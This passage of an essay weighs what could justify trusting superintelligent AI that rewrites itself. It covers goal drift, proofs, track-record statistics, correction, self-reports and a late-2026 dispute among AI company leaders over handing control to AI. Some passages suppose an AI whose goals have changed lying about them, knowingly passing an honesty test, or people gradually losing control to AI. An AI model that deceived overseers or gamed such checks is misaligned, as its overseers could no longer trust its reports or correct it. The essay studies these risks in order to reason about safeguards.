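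In all the experiments with repeated rounds, the underlying network stayed the same throughout. This probably made the systems look more stable than a system that redesigns itself would be. A prompt could drift from round to round, but the network that wrote the next version still had its original training. The network acted like the fixed reference in the simple model of drift, which keeps pulling a goal back towards its starting point. A system that redesigns its own network would change that reference too.

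The rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence. We can't extrapolate from the share of runs that converged, or the drift over 20 rounds, to thousands of redesigns. A more capable system might avoid some of the failures, for instance by repeating its tests to check whether an apparent improvement was only luck. But newer models won't necessarily do better at everything. GPT-5.1 came out more than a year after GPT-4o, yet its rewrites made its answers worse more often than GPT-4o's did.

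The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to a much more capable system. A system can keep adopting changes that it wrongly regards as progress. A short statement can influence a long series of technical choices, and the results of those choices can remain in the code. A system can also end up in a state that nobody intended, and that state can depend on something as small as whether the system has permission to stop. The experiments show that these things can happen, but not how often they would happen in a much more capable system.

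A more informative experiment would let a system retrain its own weights many times in a secure setting. Researchers would keep the original for comparison and test how each version acted when it could gain something by abandoning its values. They would also need to measure how much the system's understanding had changed, which the number of rounds may not reflect. A single new idea might change what a superintelligence thinks a patient is, whereas GPT-4o barely changed its answers after rewriting its instructions 101 times.

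## What would justify trust in these forces

Trusting a force means relying on it before seeing the result, which takes some reason to think the result will be acceptable. An accurate prediction may not provide that reason. In the example of competing hospitals, the faster-growing systems own 99% of the hospitals after 464 cycles. A patient who wants a nurse at night can accept that calculation without trusting competition to provide one. People also trust things they can't predict. A defendant may trust a jury because of how the court picked and instructed its members, without knowing what the verdict will be.

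### How far distrust should go

Carlsmith's essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes an attitude he finds in Yudkowsky's writing. Deep atheists share the ordinary atheist's belief that no good God made the world, and they also refuse to trust anything else as they would a good parent, including nature, tradition, institutions and intelligence itself.

Shaking a box of sand is unlikely to make a sandcastle, because very few arrangements of sand are sandcastles. If a good future is an equally particular arrangement, our starting assumption, before looking at any evidence, should be that a process that doesn't aim at one won't produce one. It probably won't produce an evil future either, since that is also a particular arrangement. The most likely result is a future with nothing in it that people value. Intelligence doesn't improve these odds by itself, because it helps a mind achieve its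 aims but doesn't determine what they are.

Carlsmith's first reservation about this is that the odds depend on what counts as good. Someone who only wants a world without suffering should be quite happy with a random box of sand. Evidence can also change the odds quickly. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but car owners know where to find one, and people could likewise discover that their parents are sane or their institutions competent. Vigilance also takes effort, so the possibility of danger doesn't justify checking everything. A child should check a parent's answer only if the child expects to improve on it. By that standard, people should probably defer to the hospital system about drug doses long before they do so about what a hospital is for.

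Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, adds that experiences such as a personal tragedy can change how much someone trusts the universe, often through emotion and instinct more than belief. Some of the disagreement about superintelligence may therefore come from temperament, which isn't evidence about superintelligence.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning should make people distrust one another. Suppose one nurse wants as much happiness as possible and another wants as little suffering as possible. They agree about almost every patient, because comforting someone usually serves both aims. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with pleasure and the second might empty it of anything that can suffer. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to two train lines near San Francisco that share a track for part of their route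 and then run to opposite ends of the map.

Someone who fully accepted this argument would trust nobody else with great power, and would worry that reading a book might make their own future self untrustworthy. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He questions how quickly small differences in values become large ones, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with that much power than a paperclip maker would. One reader of the essay objected that the argument implies ordinary population growth is bad for each of us, since every new person has different values and takes a small share of power.

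Carlsmith also points out that people have never relied on identical values to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, so that they don't have to find out what anyone would do with total power. But he warns that a world with many AI systems isn't safe just because none of them is a dictator. If the systems hold nearly all the power and none of them cares about people, competition between them is unlikely to help people much.

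### Living with different values

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect whose members obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their spare money on paperclips. A tolerant society would leave them alone. Carlsmith thinks people should extend similar tolerance to AI systems with strange goals, and perhaps give some of them a say in the future, as long as they don't kill, steal or enslave.

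He then supposes that the sect comes to own nearly everything by fair means, and turns most of the reachable universe into paperclips while leaving everyone else safe and comfortable. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but would not put it in the same class as an invasion. People may compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, but may not use against it the kind of force they could use against an attacker.

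This view makes trust easier to justify, because patients would only need a system that respected certain limits whatever else it wanted, not one that shared all their values on reflection. In Yudkowsky's picture, however, only force or ethics can make such limits hold. If the system is far stronger than everyone else, force won't work, and its respect for the limits has to survive every rewrite of the system.

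### Proof

One way to justify that kind of confidence is to prove that a system will behave well. Suppose engineers prove that the hospital system's first version never closes a ward without a manager's signature, and that any version with this property installs only successors that also have it. Then every later version has the property too.

Such a proof doesn't become less reliable with each rewrite. If there is a 5% chance that it rests on a false assumption, perhaps about the hardware, the risk is still 5% after a thousand rewrites, whereas a separate risk at each rewrite would add up.

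But the proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, and they can't yet specify what it means to serve what patients care about. The system could also mislead the manager into signing. The Löbian obstacle makes the second half of the proof difficult for a system that relies on its own logic to approve successors. A proof about one hospital's system wouldn't apply to its rivals. Proof is therefore a good reason to trust a few firm limits on a system, but it can't yet justify trust in the system's overall direction.

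### Track record

Suppose the system has gone through 300 rewrites and engineers have found nothing wrong with its goals. If each rewrite fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is about 5% when p is 1% and lower when p is higher, so statisticians would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. They call the general version of this calculation the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

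A failure rate of 1% per generation would be far too high for a long future, because the chance of 1,000 further safe generations would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

| Safe generations so far | Limit on the failure rate | Chance of 1,000 more at that limit | Chance of 1,000 more if all rates first seemed equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.004% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 75% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 97% |

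The third column assumes the worst rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate could be much lower. The last column is for someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then updated on the record. After n safe generations, that person's estimate of the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 1,001). For 300 generations it is 23%, which is much better than 0.004% but still a poor basis for trust.

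The real situation is worse because the generations aren't independent. Each version inherits most of its design from the one before, so a fault in the first version could be present in all 300 and cause no trouble until a particular situation arises. If the fault matters only once the system is more capable than all its overseers, and that happens in generation 400, the first 300 generations haven't tested for it. Dependence can also help, since a version that guards its goals well will tend to build successors that do the same. But an observer with only the record can't tell whether the versions share a hidden fault or are good at guarding their goals.

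Engineers also count only the failures they notice. If they notice one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 generations with no noticed failures is about 5%, not 1%.

### Understanding the mechanism

People drive over a new bridge on its first day, although it has no track record, because engineers know why it stands and roughly what load would bring it down. The same knowledge helps engineers recognize when a track record no longer applies, so they wouldn't use ten years of safe car traffic as evidence that the bridge can carry a train.

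Understanding a force can also be a reason to distrust it. Selection is perhaps the best understood of these forces, but patients have no reason to trust it unless they can influence what it rewards. The mathematics of evidence explains why well-informed minds would agree about what drugs do, but not why they would agree about what the drugs are for. Christiano's basin of attraction would be a strong reason for trust if someone confirmed that it exists. Musk relies on curiosity, but doesn't explain why a superintelligence that finds people interesting would want them to do well.

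Human kindness has a partial explanation. Carlsmith notes that people came to value things like love and friendship in an environment that contained them, so it is no coincidence that much of what they value is close at hand. Tolerance also has practical benefits, because free societies attract people. Many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. But this benefit matters most among people who need one another, and a superintelligence that could build its own scientists would have little reason to attract any.

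### The power to correct

If people can undo a system's mistakes, they don't need to be as sure about the system in advance. Suppose 1% of rewrites damage the system's goals, but people notice and reverse 99 of every 100 such failures. Then only one rewrite in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites rises from 0.004% to about 90%.

Keeping the correction rate at 99% is the hard part. People have to notice the damage, have enough power to reverse it and still want to. As the system becomes more capable than they are, they become less likely to notice the damage, and its influence on their values could remove their desire to reverse it without their noticing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in November 2026 that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our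 control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

People could also lose the power to correct AI without any AI system seizing that power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, even small improvements in AI can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including through votes and purchases. For example, a nurses' strike would hardly affect a hospital that has replaced its nurses with AI.

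### Why people trust science

Most patients have never read a drug trial, and many couldn't judge one if they did, but they have good reasons to trust medical science as a whole. Scientists publish their methods, so other laboratories can repeat their experiments, and rivals can make a reputation by finding a mistake. Scientists also share most of their aims with everyone else, since they and their children take the same drugs. The system still has serious faults, and many published results have failed to replicate.

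Public criticism would still partly apply to a superintelligence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. This access would let outsiders criticise a company's safety work, but only while they could still understand what its systems were doing. After that, other AI systems would have to be the critics, and people would need a reason to trust them too.

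Replication would carry over better, because checking a result is often much easier than finding it. A small program can check a proof that no person could have discovered, and a hospital can test whether a new drug works. But the checks need to be independent. A false result with a 5% chance of passing one laboratory's test has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent ones, but the chance stays near 5% if two copies of the same AI run the tests and make the same mistakes. Replication also can't show whether a change in a system's goals was good over the next thousand years, because no one can repeat those years.

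Shared aims are the least likely to carry over. A scientist who fakes a water safety test may end up drinking that water, but the hospital system will never be a patient, so it would share patients' aims only if its design made it do so. People would be trying to find out whether its design had that effect.

### Asking the system to vouch for itself

If people can't follow the hundredth version's reasoning, asking it whether it still serves them would tell them little, because a system with the right goals would say yes and so would nearly any system that had lost them. The system that had lost them might be lying to protect its budget, or might sincerely approve of what it had become.

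Suppose the chance that its goals are intact is 37%, the earlier figure for a hundred rewrites. If an intact system would always say yes and a changed one would say yes 95% of the time, hearing yes raises the chance only to

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.95) = 0.38

The answer would be much more informative if a changed system would rarely give it. For example, if an intact system would always report a flaw that led its managers to reduce its powers, and a changed one would do so only 20% of the time, a system's making such a report would raise the chance that it was intact to 75%. But a changed system that knew about the test might pass it on purpose.

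People could instead check the first version, which would check the second, and so on. This avoids asking a system to judge itself, but each check can fail, and the risks add up over a long series, as they do for the rewrites.

People can't step outside their own minds to check their reasoning either, and they have to use their present values to judge whether their values have improved, so some circularity is unavoidable. But other people, who make different errors and have roughly equal power, can tell them they are wrong. A superintelligence with no equals would lack that protection.

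### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. On this view, refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person. Supporters compare the handover to letting self-driving cars replace drivers once the cars are safer.

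Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also cited his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

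Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks that automating such tasks could save many lives, but that some uses of AI may have to slow down or stop, including AI that builds its successors with too little human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*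 (2026). Axios stood by its original report.

Altman and Amodei have taken similar public positions on AI and government. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

Self-driving cars are a good argument for automating driving because they make millions of separate trips, everyone can see their crashes, and a regulator can take a bad model off the road. A system that governed a society through a thousand rewrites would have only one trial, with no regulator above it. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government therefore reflects a real difference in the evidence people could have.

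But handing over many separate tasks can add up to handing over control. The hospital's managers might hand over scans, then drug doses, then staffing, then budgets, each time after the system had built an excellent record. The system would then be running the hospital, although nobody had decided that it should.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he believes people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the prediction, and argues that its supporters would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He accepts that he could be wrong, especially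 if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

### Whether control should be permanent

Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Altman saying that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and by the rule of three, a few hundred tests without a failure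 would not be enough.

The main reason to keep control for now is that people can give it up later but may never get it back if they do. Suppose handing the hospital to the system for good is worth 100 if its goals are right and nothing if they are wrong, and there is a 70% chance that they are right. Handing it over now is then worth 70 on average. If ten more years of research would raise the chance to 80%, and the delay would lose 5 in lives the system could have saved, waiting is worth 75. If never handing it over is worth 40, because human managers make many mistakes, refusing forever is the worst choice. With these made-up numbers, keeping control now is the best choice only if people are willing to give some of it up later.

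Permanent control could also make present mistakes permanent. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky's warning about ancient Greeks who impose their values on the future, though they would have rejected those values had they understood more. People today probably have blind spots too, and they could use a powerful, obedient system to enforce them. "Human control" may also mean control by a few humans, and AI systems might one day deserve a say. Much of the series these essays come from is about what can go wrong with the urge to control.

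The hospital's managers could keep the power to overrule the system, while patients and courts kept the power to overrule the managers. A later generation could then give the system more authority or take some back, unless an earlier decision had made that impossible.
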